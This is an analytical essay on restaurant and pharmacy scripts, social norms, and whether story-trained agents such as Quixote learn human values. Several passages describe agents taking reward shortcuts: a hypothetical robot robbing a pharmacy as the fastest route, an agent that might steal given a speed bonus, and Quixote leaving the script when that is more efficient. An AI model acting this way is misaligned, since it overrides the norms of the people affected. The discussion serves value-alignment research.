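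Bicchieri draws a similar distinction, but her question removes the other people who follow a rule instead of the authority behind it, as Turiel's does. Bicchieri and McNally (2018) note in *Shrieking Sirens* that people's preference for following a moral norm typically doesn't depend on whether others follow it. Bicchieri suggests testing this by asking someone who normally tells the truth whether he would continue in a world where people systematically lied. If he says that it would be stupid to continue, his honesty depended on others being honest in return.

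The pharmacist's check involves both conventional and moral rules. If a government let people buy a certain medicine without a prescription, nobody would object to a pharmacist selling it without asking for one. But whatever the government decided, it would still be wrong for a pharmacist to give someone a drug they knew would poison that person. The prescription requirement is conventional in Turiel's sense, although its purpose is to prevent harm.

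### What scripts contribute to norms

Bicchieri thinks scripts are part of how norms work. People can weigh up their options, but she argues that they often take a quicker route, which she calls heuristic. When they enter a place, they look for cues, compare the situation with similar ones they remember, and so recall the relevant script and the norms that apply. The norm a person follows therefore depends on what kind of situation they think they are in. After a meal, for example, a person should pay in a restaurant, but offering money at a friend's house would probably offend the cook.

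Bicchieri and McNally go further and describe social norms as "grounded in scripts". They argue that the expectations behind a norm come from particular scripts and schemata (more general structures of knowledge, about people or roles as well as events). They therefore warn that campaigns against practices such as open defecation or female genital cutting can fail if organisers ignore how people understand the situation in which the practice occurs.

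If they are right, a script is necessary for following a social norm but isn't enough. Knowing the restaurant script lets a diner recognise that payment comes next and expect other diners to pay. To follow the norm, she must also believe that the staff and the other diners expect payment from her. A plot graph can therefore supply something like Bicchieri's empirical expectations, but not the normative ones.

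*Social Norms and Unthinkable Options*, a philosophy paper that builds on Bicchieri's work, proposes that scripts sometimes remove the forbidden options before a person starts to deliberate. This applies mainly to rules that have become second nature, such as how to eat, dress and talk. In the paper's example, young men with long hair could start a public argument in the 1960s because they made people notice an option that most had never considered. The paper says this hypothesis would take empirical research to establish. If it is correct, it may explain why crowd workers rarely record rules. Someone who never thinks of walking out of a restaurant without paying has no reason to write that the diner had to pay.

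### Three reasons for an order

People may do one thing before another because they must (a cause), because somebody requires it (a rule), or because that is how it usually goes (a habit). "Cause" here includes anything that makes the next event possible. Bower and colleagues similarly described the restaurant script as a sequence in which "one action enables the next".

To find out which reason lies behind an arrow from event a to event b, imagine b happening without a:

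- If b is impossible, or the activity fails, the arrow stands for a cause.
- If b can happen but someone objects, it stands for a rule.
- If b can happen and people are at most surprised, it stands for a habit.

Here is one way of sorting the 14 arrows of the pharmacy graph by this test:

| Arrow | What happens without the earlier event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer orders → pharmacist asks for prescription | A pharmacist who asks everyone at the counter seems a little abrupt | Habit |
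| Pharmacist asks → customer produces prescription | Customers can hand it over unprompted | Habit |
| Pharmacist asks → customer can't produce prescription | There is no request to fail to meet | Cause |
| Customer can't produce it → pharmacist refuses to sell | A customer with a valid prescription would complain | Rule |
| Customer produces it → pharmacist checks it | There is nothing to check | Cause |
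| Pharmacist checks it → pharmacist delivers drugs | The pharmacist's employer and the authorities object | Rule |
| Pharmacist delivers drugs → customer swipes a card | Many shops take payment first | Habit |
| Pharmacist delivers drugs → customer pays cash | Many shops take payment first | Habit |
| Customer swipes a card → customer takes the receipt | The shop objects to a receipt for money it never got | Rule |
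| Customer pays cash → customer takes the receipt | The shop objects to a receipt for money it never got | Rule |
| Customer pays cash → customer takes change | There is no change to take | Cause |
| Pharmacist refuses to sell → customer leaves | The customer can give up and go before hearing the refusal | Habit |
| Customer takes the receipt → customer leaves | The customer has no receipt | Habit |
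| Customer takes change → customer leaves | The shop keeps a few coins | Habit |

Seven of the 14 arrows represent habits, four rules and three causes. Some of these labels are arguable. For example, one could say that a piece of paper isn't a receipt unless someone has paid, which would make those two arrows causes. But no reasonable sorting would put all the arrows under one heading, yet they all look the same in the graph. Li writes in his introduction that precedence relations "coincide with causal and temporal precedence information", but by this sorting only three of the 14 are causal.

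The table has no row for leaving without paying, because no arrow joins payment to leaving. The graph prevents it only indirectly, by requiring the receipt before leaving and payment before the receipt. An arrow that represents only a habit therefore helps to enforce the most important rule of the visit. If a researcher noticed that customers often decline the receipt and marked it as optional, this protection would disappear. Under the generation rules described earlier, an event doesn't have to wait for an optional parent, so a customer who had produced a prescription could leave before the check, the delivery and the payment. To prevent this, the researcher would have to add arrows from the two ways of paying to leaving. Someone who knew which arrows stood for rules would see the problem before making the change.

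More stories would not help a program tell which arrows represent social norms and which represent only the usual order. If all ten writers put the check before the delivery and the receipt before leaving, Scheherazade gives both arrows the same confidence. A rule that people often break could even get a lower confidence than a harmless habit that everyone follows.

### Why order in a text doesn't show a cause

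Because Schank and Abelson described a script as a causal chain, some researchers have tried to recover the causes from text. Weber, Rudinger and Van Durme (2020), in *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge*, argued that earlier programs were wrong to measure how likely one event is once another has occurred. They point out that this probability can be high only because both events belong to the same context. In many stories, people who eat popcorn later cry, because they are watching a sad film. Knowing the order of events doesn't solve the problem, since the popcorn does come before the tears. Similarly, evacuations and donations are linked because hurricanes lead to both.

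An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 stories, each with one character, involve a sad film. In those 100 stories, 60 characters eat popcorn and half of all characters cry. In the other 900, 40 characters eat popcorn and 5% of all characters cry. Within each group, characters are equally likely to cry with or without popcorn. Overall, though, 32 of the 100 who eat popcorn cry (30 + 2), compared with 63 of the 900 who don't (20 + 43), or 7%. Popcorn appears to make crying more than four times as likely, although it makes no difference within either group.

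Weber and colleagues replace the usual probability with the probability under an intervention. They imagine someone secretly editing a story so that event e₁ happens, and ask how much more a reader then expects event e₂. The calculation is

p(e₂ given do(e₁)) = average over contexts c of p(e₂ given e₁ and c)

Here "do" marks an event that someone has inserted, and the average weights each context by how often it occurs in all the stories, not only in those that contain e₁. In the example, this gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5% both with and without popcorn, so the false link disappears.

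The difficulty is that the context includes events the text leaves out. A story may mention the popcorn and the tears but not the film. For 2,000 passages, the researchers therefore paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate whether each of six candidate events had probably happened earlier without being mentioned. The workers agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement). The program first learned from 7,101 novels by unpublished authors, and the researchers then adjusted it with the workers' ratings.

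They compared this program with one that used PMI, the association score from Chambers and Jurafsky's work on news, and with a language model over events. In one test, each program proposed two events that might have come just before a given event, for 150 events. In another, each proposed a fourth event to follow a chain of three. People rated from 0 to 100 the chance that the later event happened afterwards or as a result:

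| Program | Event before a given event | Event after a chain of three |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| Language model | 36.0 | 57.4 |
| PMI | 34.9 | 44.3 |

The causal program's lead was statistically significant in the first test. In the second, it was significantly better than PMI but not than the language model. For an event that might come before someone falling, the causal program gave tripping, the language model gave coming and PMI gave featuring. The language model relied so heavily on common events that "came" made up 30% of its answers in the first test.

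In the third test, a version of the narrative cloze, the researchers counted how often the missing event was among a program's top 100 guesses. The language model scored 65.3% and the causal program 5.6%. When the researchers left out every case whose answer was one of the 200 most frequent events, the language model fell to 1.7% and the causal program rose to 8.2%. Weber and colleagues take this as evidence that the causal program is better at finding the informative events of a script, though 8.2% is still low.

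The method removes some false links, but it can't distinguish causes from rules or habits. Weber and colleagues stress that an event in their model is a property of the text, not something that happened in the world. They measure how one mention changes a reader's expectation of another, and rules and habits change expectations too. A reader who learns that a diner has eaten will expect her to pay, although eating doesn't cause the payment. One of their examples of a causally relevant pair is watching a film and eating popcorn, which the test above would class as a habit. The raters' question also covered events that merely happened afterwards, so a high rating isn't evidence of a cause.

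The researchers also assume that novels tell events in the order they happened, and they acknowledge that their way of estimating the average is biased. Better estimates would not remove the main difficulty, because they would still describe what readers expect. The method doesn't test whether anyone would object to a missing step.

### Breaking the routine on purpose

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel investigated that question by having people break routines, in what became known as breaching experiments. His *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities* (1964) deals with the assumptions behind ordinary life. In one experiment, he told students to behave like lodgers in their own homes for between 15 minutes and an hour, being polite, avoiding personal topics and using formal address. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, they were also to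 speak only when spoken to. In another experiment, people tried to bargain in a chain store over an item with a fixed price.

According to Scambler, in *Sociological Theorists*, the families of the students who pretended to be lodgers were confused, shocked and outraged, and the students reported that relatives found them rude. Hardly anyone would list "don't be too polite to your mother" as a rule of home life, yet breaking it brought objections. The experiment supports the method of imagining a step changed or missing, since a reaction can reveal a rule that people would not think to write down. The evidence is limited because it consists of the students' own accounts, and they knew what they were looking for.

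The experiment also shows that surprise can turn into objection. The families may have been puzzled at first and become angry once they took the politeness for coldness or mockery. Whether people treat a behavior as a habit or a rule therefore depends partly on what they think a departure from it means. For example, a customer who tears up the receipt in front of the cashier seems to mean something by it, unlike one who leaves it on the counter.

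Imagining a reaction is also less reliable than provoking one. Bicchieri cites a study from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Asking these landlords whether people would object to such a rental would have suggested far more disapproval than there was. Bicchieri still considers the norm real, because people act on what they believe others expect, even when they are wrong.

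### Paying, receipts, tips and greetings

Leaving a restaurant without paying is the clearest case of a broken rule. The diner got her meal, but the owner objects and may call the police. Paying is a legal duty, a social norm and partly a moral matter. Prices and money are conventions, but the owner has still lost the cost of the food. Many people would also think they ought to pay even if they saw everyone else walk out, so by Bicchieri's test their preference for paying is unconditional.

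Taking the receipt is a habit, because skipping it normally gets no reaction. If a shop posts a guard at the exit to check receipts, a customer without one will face an objection. The same arrow in the graph then stands for a rule, even though the order of events has not changed and the stories might be identical.

Tipping fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm closely. The diner has already eaten and paid the bill, so the visit doesn't depend on the tip, and the law usually doesn't require one. In the United States, a waiter who gets nothing may well object, and so may the diner's companions. A tip costs money, and a traveller who will never return has no selfish reason to leave one. She tips because she believes that others do and that the waiter expects it of her. In a country where nobody expects a tip, tipping doesn't meet the definition, and leaving money may surprise people.

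Bowing instead of shaking hands doesn't quite fit the test, because the person replaces a step instead of skipping it. The greeting still works if the other person understands it, and the likely reaction is mild surprise, since shaking hands is a convention that could have been different. Leaving out the greeting is more likely to offend. The norm is to greet the other person, and the local convention is to do it by shaking hands. A plot graph learned from stories in which people shake hands would represent both as a single event.

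## Whether learning scripts teaches norms

The researchers behind Scheherazade expected its scripts to help programs behave properly as well as tell stories. Li wrote in his thesis that "respecting social conventions requires us to follow existing scripts", because nobody can work out from first principles whether to bow or shake hands. His proposed uses for Scheherazade include training people for situations in a foreign culture, such as a job interview in Japan, and helping autistic children follow social conventions.

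Li treats scripts as necessary for respecting conventions. Mark Riedl, who supervised his thesis, and Brent Harrison suggested that stories could be enough. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), they hypothesised that a program that reads and understands stories can learn "the values tacitly held by the culture" behind them. Their system, Quixote, turns a plot graph from Scheherazade into rewards, so that an agent (a program that chooses its own actions) earns points for acting as the characters in the stories do. They add, in a passage reprinted by Ethical Psychology (2016), that the learned values can be complete enough to align a program's values with humanity's.

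The researchers' standard example is a robot that has to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. According to Georgia Tech's press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), such a robot might learn that robbing the pharmacy is the fastest way, whereas Quixote would reward it for waiting in line and paying. In the release, Riedl says the technique suits robots with a limited purpose and is only a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning.

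The argument from stories to values seems to need three premises:

1. Stories show conduct that the writers' society accepts.
2. What many stories have in common is the accepted part.
3. An agent that keeps to the common part respects the society's norms.

All three are plausible for a visit to a pharmacy, but each can fail.

### Stories about crimes

Workers who describe a typical visit to a pharmacy have no reason to include a theft, so their stories mostly show accepted conduct. This is because the researchers chose a lawful situation. The nine situations used to test Li's system also included a bank robbery and the discovery of an affair, and the system learned the robbery about as well as the lawful routines.

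*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) went on to use Quixote to train agents to act out the robbery. The setting is Robbery World, a simulated bank with a robber (John), a teller (Sally), the police and 97 possible actions. Harrison and Riedl first tried two ordinary rewards without any stories. When the reward was for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John. When it was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left. They counted both results as failures. The arrest skipped every earlier event in the stories, and the silent theft didn't match any story, because in all of them John deals with Sally or the police.

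They then derived rewards from the crowd's robbery stories, which they say define "the space of acceptable behaviors". Elsewhere in the paper they call this a space of believable behaviours, which is more accurate. A robber who empties the register without speaking to anyone probably does less harm than one who points a gun at Sally, but only the robbery with the gun resembles the stories. The press release describes Quixote as learning to act like the protagonist of a story instead of the antagonist, but the protagonist of these stories is the robber.

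*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Riedl's group, presents stories as a way to make an agent follow common sense, behave safely or take on a particular role in a game. This technique is neutral in the same way, because it can teach any role and so can't determine which roles are good.

A human reader learns from the robbery stories that people condemn robbery, since Sally cries, someone presses an alarm and the police handcuff John. The plot graph contains these only as further events, and it allows both a sequence in which John escapes and one in which he is arrested. This is partly a result of how Scheherazade collects its stories. Riedl and Harrison write, in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots*, that stories contain "examples of proper and improper behavior". Fables and novels do, and they often make clear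 which is which through a character's fate or a narrator's comment. Scheherazade's workers write one plain action per sentence. Riedl and Harrison's claim could therefore be true of stories in general but not of scripts learned from stories like these.

### Common acts that are wrong and rare acts that are right

Even in an ordinary situation, what most people do may be wrong. If Scheherazade learned the script for applying for a permit in a place where bribery is widespread, Quixote would reward an agent for paying the bribe.

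Conversely, nearly everyone would approve of a customer who left the queue to help someone who had collapsed, and many would think it wrong to stay in line. But few visits to a pharmacy include a collapse, so perhaps one writer in 60 would mention one, and Scheherazade would discard the sentence as noise.

Quixote's rewards would also discourage an agent from helping. In Robbery World, Harrison and Riedl multiply the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step the agent has to wait for it. If a robot in a pharmacy used the same setting and helping took five steps, everything it could still earn from the visit would be worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, of its former value. Helping earns no points because it isn't in the graph, so the robot would do better by staying in line.

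Researchers could add an event for helping someone who collapses, but they would then need others for a fire, a lost child and a customer who has dropped her wallet. VICE's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil* quotes a more general warning from Riedl and Harrison's paper that an agent trained on stories may still show "psychotic-appearing behavior" in extreme circumstances, although someone collapsing in a queue is not a very extreme case.

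### Forbidden acts and acts nobody mentions

The pharmacy graph contains neither stealing medicine nor asking a question about side effects, so it can't show that people forbid only the first.

Quixote inherits the problem. According to VICE, the agent earns rewards for doing what people do in the stories and penalties for doing otherwise. If the question isn't in the stories, asking it counts as a departure just as stealing does. Riedl accurately said, in a remark that appears in the forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, that Quixote has not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after reading the stories.

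This kind of preference depends on the size of the rewards. If a researcher adds a large bonus for speed, the agent may start to steal, and the same bonus would be needed to make it skip the receipt. People also break norms when they have enough to gain, but they usually need to gain much more to steal than to leave without a receipt.

Quixote can also lose norms when it adapts the graph to an agent. Workers don't know which actions an agent will have, so Quixote compares the sentences of each event with the labels of the agent's actions and deletes every event without a sufficiently similar label. In Robbery World, this left 2,936 different plots with a similarity threshold of 0.6, 52 with 0.7 and three with 0.8. The number probably falls because plots become identical once enough of their events are deleted. Suppose the pharmacy stories mention a customer who "pays cash" and the robot's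 only matching action has the label "complete transaction". If the two phrases are not similar enough, Quixote removes payment from every plot, and the robot gets no reward for paying, although every writer included it.

### Three replies

People can choose which situations to teach, so they don't have to give a household robot the robbery graph. This works for Scheherazade, because someone has to name each situation and pay for the stories. But the judgement that robbery is wrong then comes from the person who chooses, so the program has not learned it.

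Riedl is also reluctant to rely on such choices. He told VICE that anyone who selects stories claims to know better than society what is right, and that he would include everything available from a culture, from the Bible to science fiction, to find its "average behavior". Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist whom VICE also interviewed, thought that some filtering was unavoidable and called it a political question. If Riedl's larger plan includes every story, he can't answer the objection about crimes by selecting stories, and has to assume that the average behavior is good, or at least good enough.

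A better reply is that conformity is a cautious default. A robot that knows almost nothing about people will do less harm in a pharmacy by copying an ordinary customer than by inventing its own plan. Ordinary customers have made many visits, and other people would have objected if their usual conduct were seriously offensive, so the robot can benefit from such objections without knowing what they were.

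This is right for routine visits but gives no guidance once something unusual happens. A designer could reduce the danger by having the robot stop and ask a person whenever events leave the graph, instead of treating every departure as a fault. Harrison and Riedl explain that their Quixote agent, by contrast, can depart from the stories if this lets it reach its goal more efficiently. They present this as an advantage because the stories have gaps, but it also makes the agent most likely to leave the script where following it is inconvenient.

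The third reply is that norms shape what people usually do, so common behaviour is evidence of a norm. An invented example shows how strong this evidence might be. Suppose that norms require 20% of the possible steps in a situation. Of the required steps, 90% are common, and of the others, 30% are common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a norm requires a common step is

P(required given common) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 0.43

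The probability that a norm requires a step that is not common is 0.02 / 0.58, or about 0.03. Learning that a step is common therefore more than doubles the probability that a norm requires it, but the step is still more likely to be a habit. Other numbers would give other results, and the evidence becomes weaker as more harmless habits become common. It is reasonable to use a learned script to choose which steps to ask people about, but it is a poor basis for concluding that those steps are obligatory.

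### How people infer what is right from what is common

People themselves infer what is right from what is common. *Bidirectional Associations Between Descriptive and Injunctive Norms* (Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas, 2015) found a strong association between "common" and "moral" using an implicit association test, which measures how readily people pair one concept with another. In further experiments, participants inferred that common behaviour was right and that right behaviour was common, and they confused the two kinds of information when they tried to recall it. Being told how frequent a behaviour was also affected their own moral judgements.

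*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which participants judged both selfish and generous behaviour as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common than when it was rare. Selfish behaviour does not become kinder when it is common, so inferring that it is more moral probably misleads people. The participants had seen how others behaved in an artificial interaction, which is very different from the customs of a real pharmacy.

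These studies explain why a plot graph can look like a set of rules. A reader who sees that customers always take the receipt before leaving may feel that customers should do so. The studies show that people infer what should be done from what is usually done, but they don't show that this inference is sound. A program that made the same inference would make the same mistakes as people.

The word "normal" may also affect the stories workers write. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, found that people's idea of what is normal depends on both what they think is average and what they think is ideal. Someone who thinks people watch four hours of television a day but should ideally watch two will tend to call a number in between normal. If this applies to scripts, workers describing how a visit normally goes will make it somewhat more polite and orderly than real visits.

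This gives Riedl and Harrison some support, because it would tilt the stories towards conduct that the writers approve of. It would also make the scripts less accurate as records of what people do. Since the writers don't mark where they have improved on reality, a program can't tell which parts are idealized. For the robbery, the ideal may simply be a good example of a robbery, with a gun, a note and a frightened teller.

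### Whether language models blend the two

Large language models learn from advice columns, sermons and laws as well as from accounts of what people do, so they might seem a better source of norms than a plot graph. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model asked for an example mixes what is statistically usual (the "descriptive component") with what is ideal (the "prescriptive component").

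Their clearest experiment uses an invented hobby called "glubbing", so that a model can't rely on what it already knows. They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly or daily hours (the prompt didn't specify a period), drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. Each number had a grade from A+ to D−. They then asked the model to pick a sample number of hours and, in separate runs, to report the average. Only the grades changed between versions, and the figures are averages over 100 runs:

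| Which hours received the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Average of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| The highest | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| The lowest | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Those nearest the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 gave the correct average every time, so miscalculation doesn't explain why its samples shifted towards better grades. The shift was much larger when fewer hours earned better grades (8.5 hours) than when more hours did (1.8 hours), and the theory doesn't explain this difference.

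For 500 real quantities, the researchers asked for the average, the ideal and a sample. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and simply "the number of hours". They measured the shift as

shift = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

The sign is 1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. For example, if the average is 4 hours, the ideal is 2 and the sample is 3, the shift is (4 − 3) × 1 = 1. A positive shift means that the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. This was true of 304 (68%) of the 444 quantities that could be compared, and chance would give about half.

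The 50% baseline may be too low. In many quantities, a few extreme cases raise the average above the typical value. For example, most people who miss work through illness miss a few days, while some miss months. A fair sample would then usually fall below the average, and the ideal number of sick days is below the average too. The sample would therefore usually be on the same side of the average as the ideal, even if the ideal had no influence on it. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew the distribution and changed only the grades, so it is the stronger evidence.

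The blend can matter in practice. Sivaprasad and colleagues had the model act as a doctor and estimate recovery times, in weeks, for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate was shifted from the average it gave toward the ideal, which was usually a shorter recovery. A hospital that planned its beds with such estimates would expect patients to leave sooner than they do.

Instruction tuning may instead explain GPT-4's accurate averages and inaccurate samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models can describe a distribution correctly but can't draw random values from it, and attributes this to the tuning. The controls in the glubbing experiment don't rule out this explanation, because the researchers' statistical test mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another,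 and a model that answered "45" every time would have passed.

But a general failure to sample doesn't explain why the samples moved up or down with the grades, or the results for models that had not yet had instruction training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model gave samples on the ideal side 73% of the time before that training and 78% after it. The smallest Llama-2 model did so 54% of the time before, which was not clearly different from chance, and 61% after. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, and instruction training adds to it. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

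Sivaprasad and colleagues also compared the shifts in models with those in people and found no correlation (−0.02). They conclude that models and people share a way of choosing samples but not the same ideals. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because it measures how far a sample moves towards the ideal as a fraction of the distance between the average and the ideal. Two groups could agree on the ideal number of hours of television and still differ in how strongly it influences their samples.

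So a routine written by a language model may contain some norms, but not in a usable form. GPT-4o-mini's typical day, with its advice about sleep and setting goals, may be an example. The text doesn't show which parts describe what people do and which describe what they approve of, so a reader who wants only one has to separate them.

### Asking people what would be wrong

Researchers can ask about departures from the script instead of inferring norms from what stories have in common. In *Socially Computed Scripts to Support Social Problem Solving Skills*, Boujarwah, Abowd and Arriaga (2012) had crowd workers help build scripts for teaching people with autism about social situations. The workers supplied the usual steps, obstacles that might arise, and possible solutions. Li and colleagues suggested asking this sort of question to find unusual variations of a script.

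Scripts with obstacles are more useful than a bare sequence to a person who finds unexpected changes difficult, because they include what to do next. They also partly cover the case of the customer who collapses, if a worker thinks of it. But an obstacle doesn't necessarily violate a norm. If asked what could go wrong at a pharmacy, workers might say that the card reader fails, the medicine is out of stock or somebody pushes in front, and only the last of these breaks a norm.

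A researcher could separate these cases by asking workers whether the visit could continue, whether anyone would object, and whether the act would still be wrong if nobody objected. Asking 20 people about each of the 14 arrows in the pharmacy graph would produce 280 sets of answers at modest cost. The answers would still be opinions about how other people would react, and the Oregon landlords show that such opinions can be badly wrong. Workers would probably also name striking offences, such as theft, and overlook subtler ones, such as reading the label on a stranger's medicine.

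Another remedy is to learn from stories whose authors have already marked what is wrong. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) uses *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in *Highlights* magazine. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so each description of an action comes with a label. The researchers trained programs to classify these descriptions as normative (in line with a society's norms) or non-normative, then tested them on two unrelated tasks with little or no further training. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) extends this work by using such a classifier to steer agents in text-based worlds towards normative actions while they pursue a task.

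These data address the plot graph's weakness because they include forbidden acts and label them as forbidden. A classifier could presumably mark pulling a gun on a teller as wrong, which Scheherazade can't do, and helping someone who has collapsed as right, even though no pharmacy script contains it. The labels have limits. The 2021 paper notes that Gallant is an exemplary child in Western society at the time of the comics. The strip also teaches manners and fairness to children, so it covers little of a pharmacist's duties.

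The two kinds of data could complement each other. A plot graph lists what usually comes next in a particular place, but not whether it is right. The classifier evaluates single actions without information about the routine. A program could take candidate actions from the graph and reject those that the classifier marks as wrong. The program would still need some way to detect that a person on the floor is a reason to leave the queue.

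## Whose routines the stories record

A plot graph describes the customs of the people who wrote its stories. Li trusts those writers because their stories draw on memories of "cultural conventions as consensus among members of a society". This assumes that the writers belong to that society and that its members agree on the conventions.

For foreign cultures, where experts are expensive or may not exist, Li proposes using stories by "English-speaking non-experts" with some experience of the culture and the situation. One of his examples is greeting people in Samoa. His description covers both a Samoan who writes English and a tourist who once spent a week there.

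### Who writes for Mechanical Turk

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for 28 months from March 2015 (*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, 2018). They posted a short questionnaire every 15 minutes, paid five cents per response, and received 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers. About 75% of the workers lived in the United States and 16% in India. The next largest shares were in Canada (1.1%), Britain (0.7%) and the Philippines (0.35%).

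The true share from India is probably lower, because Indian workers were more likely than others to take the survey. Difallah and colleagues corrected for this using how often each worker came back, and estimated the share at 10% to 14%.

The workers also differed from the American population in age and income:

| | Mechanical Turk | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Born after 1970 | 80% | 60% |
| Born after 1980 | 60% | 40% |
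| Born after 1990 | 20% | 20% |
| Median household income | $47,000 | $57,000 |
| Household income above $100,000 | 12.5% | 26.5% |

The age figures compare workers from all countries with Americans aged 18 to 67, while the income figures cover only American workers. But CloudResearch, which recruits workers from the site for researchers, reports that American workers are younger than the population but resemble it in income, race and the balance of men and women.

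Difallah and colleagues didn't ask about education. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that American workers on the site were better educated than working Americans overall. An earlier study, *Who Are the Crowdworkers?*, described a growing group of young, well-educated Indian workers. These workers can't represent India as a whole because the site is only in English.

If the writers of a set of 60 stories matched the 2015–2017 survey, about 45 would be American and six to ten Indian. The chance that at least one came from the Philippines would be about 19%. Li collected his stories before the survey began, and an even larger share of his writers may have been American. Difallah and colleagues write that Amazon restricted enrolment from other countries in 2012, and they believe it lifted the restriction around May 2016.

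The share of workers who were American also varied with the time of day. It was about 45% at 10:00 UTC, which is early morning in New York, but about 90% at midnight UTC. Two researchers could post the same request for 60 stories at different hours and get them from quite different groups.

A Samoan script would be hard to collect this way. Difallah and colleagues estimate that at least 100,000 people work on the site, but only about 2,450 are available at any moment. At the survey's percentages, about nine of those 2,450 would be in the Philippines. Samoa isn't among the 20 countries with the most workers, so a request for Samoan customs would mostly reach people who know Samoa only as visitors, if at all.

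### How a majority becomes a rule

Scheherazade's test for order can turn the custom of a small majority into a rule. In an invented example, 60 writers describe a meal, and all of them mention both eating and paying. These are the confidences that the thesis formula gives for the order in which paying comes first:

| Pay before eating | Pay after eating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 29 | 0.55 |
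| 32 | 28 | 0.65 |
| 33 | 27 | 0.74 |
| 34 | 26 | 0.82 |

With the usual threshold of 0.7, a split of 32 to 28 leaves the two events unordered, so the graph allows both customs, unless the program later restores the link. A split of 33 to 27 is enough for an arrow. With a split of 34 to 26, the graph forbids the order that 43% of the writers described. The formula that Li and colleagues printed in 2012 gives this split an even higher confidence, 0.88. With integer programming and its usual threshold of 0.5, even a split of 31 to 29 is enough, unless the arrow conflicts with stronger ones.

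Collecting more stories makes this worse. If 600 people wrote stories and split in the same proportion, 340 to 260, the confidence would exceed 0.999. Such high confidence is reasonable if there is one true order and some writers get it wrong, but not if two groups have different customs. In that case, the 260 writers would be reporting their own custom correctly, but the program would treat their stories as noise.

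Mutual exclusion can't preserve both versions here, because it depends only on which events occur in a story, not on their order. Paying occurs in all 60 stories, so its presence doesn't help predict whether any other event occurs, and its mutual information with every other event is zero.

The program can preserve customs that consist of different events by marking those events as mutually exclusive. Suppose that 54 of 60 writers have two people shake hands and the other six have them bow. The mutual information between the two events is 0.33 nats, far above the 0.05 threshold, and six bows are enough to form an event. The program therefore keeps the bow, which a tenth of the writers use, although it forbids an order of paying that 43% of them use.

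This protection depends on writers mentioning the greeting. If 24 writers describe a handshake, six describe a bow and 30 don't mention a greeting, the score falls to 0.055, just above the threshold. With slightly fewer mentions, the program would stop treating the handshake and the bow as alternatives, and a generated story could include both.

The fast-food stories show the same protection on real data. Li and colleagues report that about half the writers walked into the restaurant and half drove up to the window. The two kinds of visit have different events, such as waiting in line and driving to the window, so a graph with exclusions can keep them separate.

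A program might also keep both payment times by accident, because it groups steps partly by where each sentence falls in its story. If it puts early and late payments in separate events, those events would exclude each other and the graph would allow either custom. Whether this happens depends on how much weight the researcher gives to position.

Some variation in the stories disappears before any counting. In an early attempt to collect stories about a date at the cinema, one writer included a friend of John's who insisted on sitting with the couple. Li describes the story as creative, and he later changed the instructions to ask explicitly for only the most typical or mundane stories. This was reasonable, because the program can't distinguish an inventive story from a nonsensical one. But in a community where a relative normally accompanies an unmarried couple, a third person at the cinema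 would be mundane. A writer from such a community might also leave the relative out, assuming that "typical" means typical for most Americans.

### John, Sally and the car

The version of Li's cinema-date graph that he learned by integer programming has 33 events. Four name a person: John drives to Sally's, John picks Sally up, Sally enters the car, and John meets Sally at the theater. No event has Sally driving to John's house. This pattern could come from the writers or from the researchers, who supplied the cast and the opening line about John and Sally.

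The researchers made the couple a man and a woman, so no number of stories could produce a script for a date between two women. The opening line also names John first, which may encourage writers to make him the one who acts. Li and colleagues had a traditional date in mind when they explained their aim in 2012. They wrote about a boy who asks a girl out and a system that should know when it is okay for him to hold her hand.

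But the opening line doesn't say who drives, so that part of the pattern must come from the writers, even if the order of the names influenced them. Li's sample stories provide more evidence. To turn a sequence of events into a finished story, Scheherazade chooses among sentences that workers wrote. These are the people who act in four versions of the date that Li prints:

| Event in the graph | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
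|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy tickets | Both | Both | John | Both |
| Put arms around | John | John | John | John |
| Hug | John | John | John | John |

The graph's labels for these events don't mention either person, yet John starts the physical contact every time. Paying is shared more evenly, as the couple usually buy the tickets together and Sally pays for the snacks in one version. Four stories are a small sample, and the program chose the sentences for their style, so the table doesn't show how often workers wrote each version.

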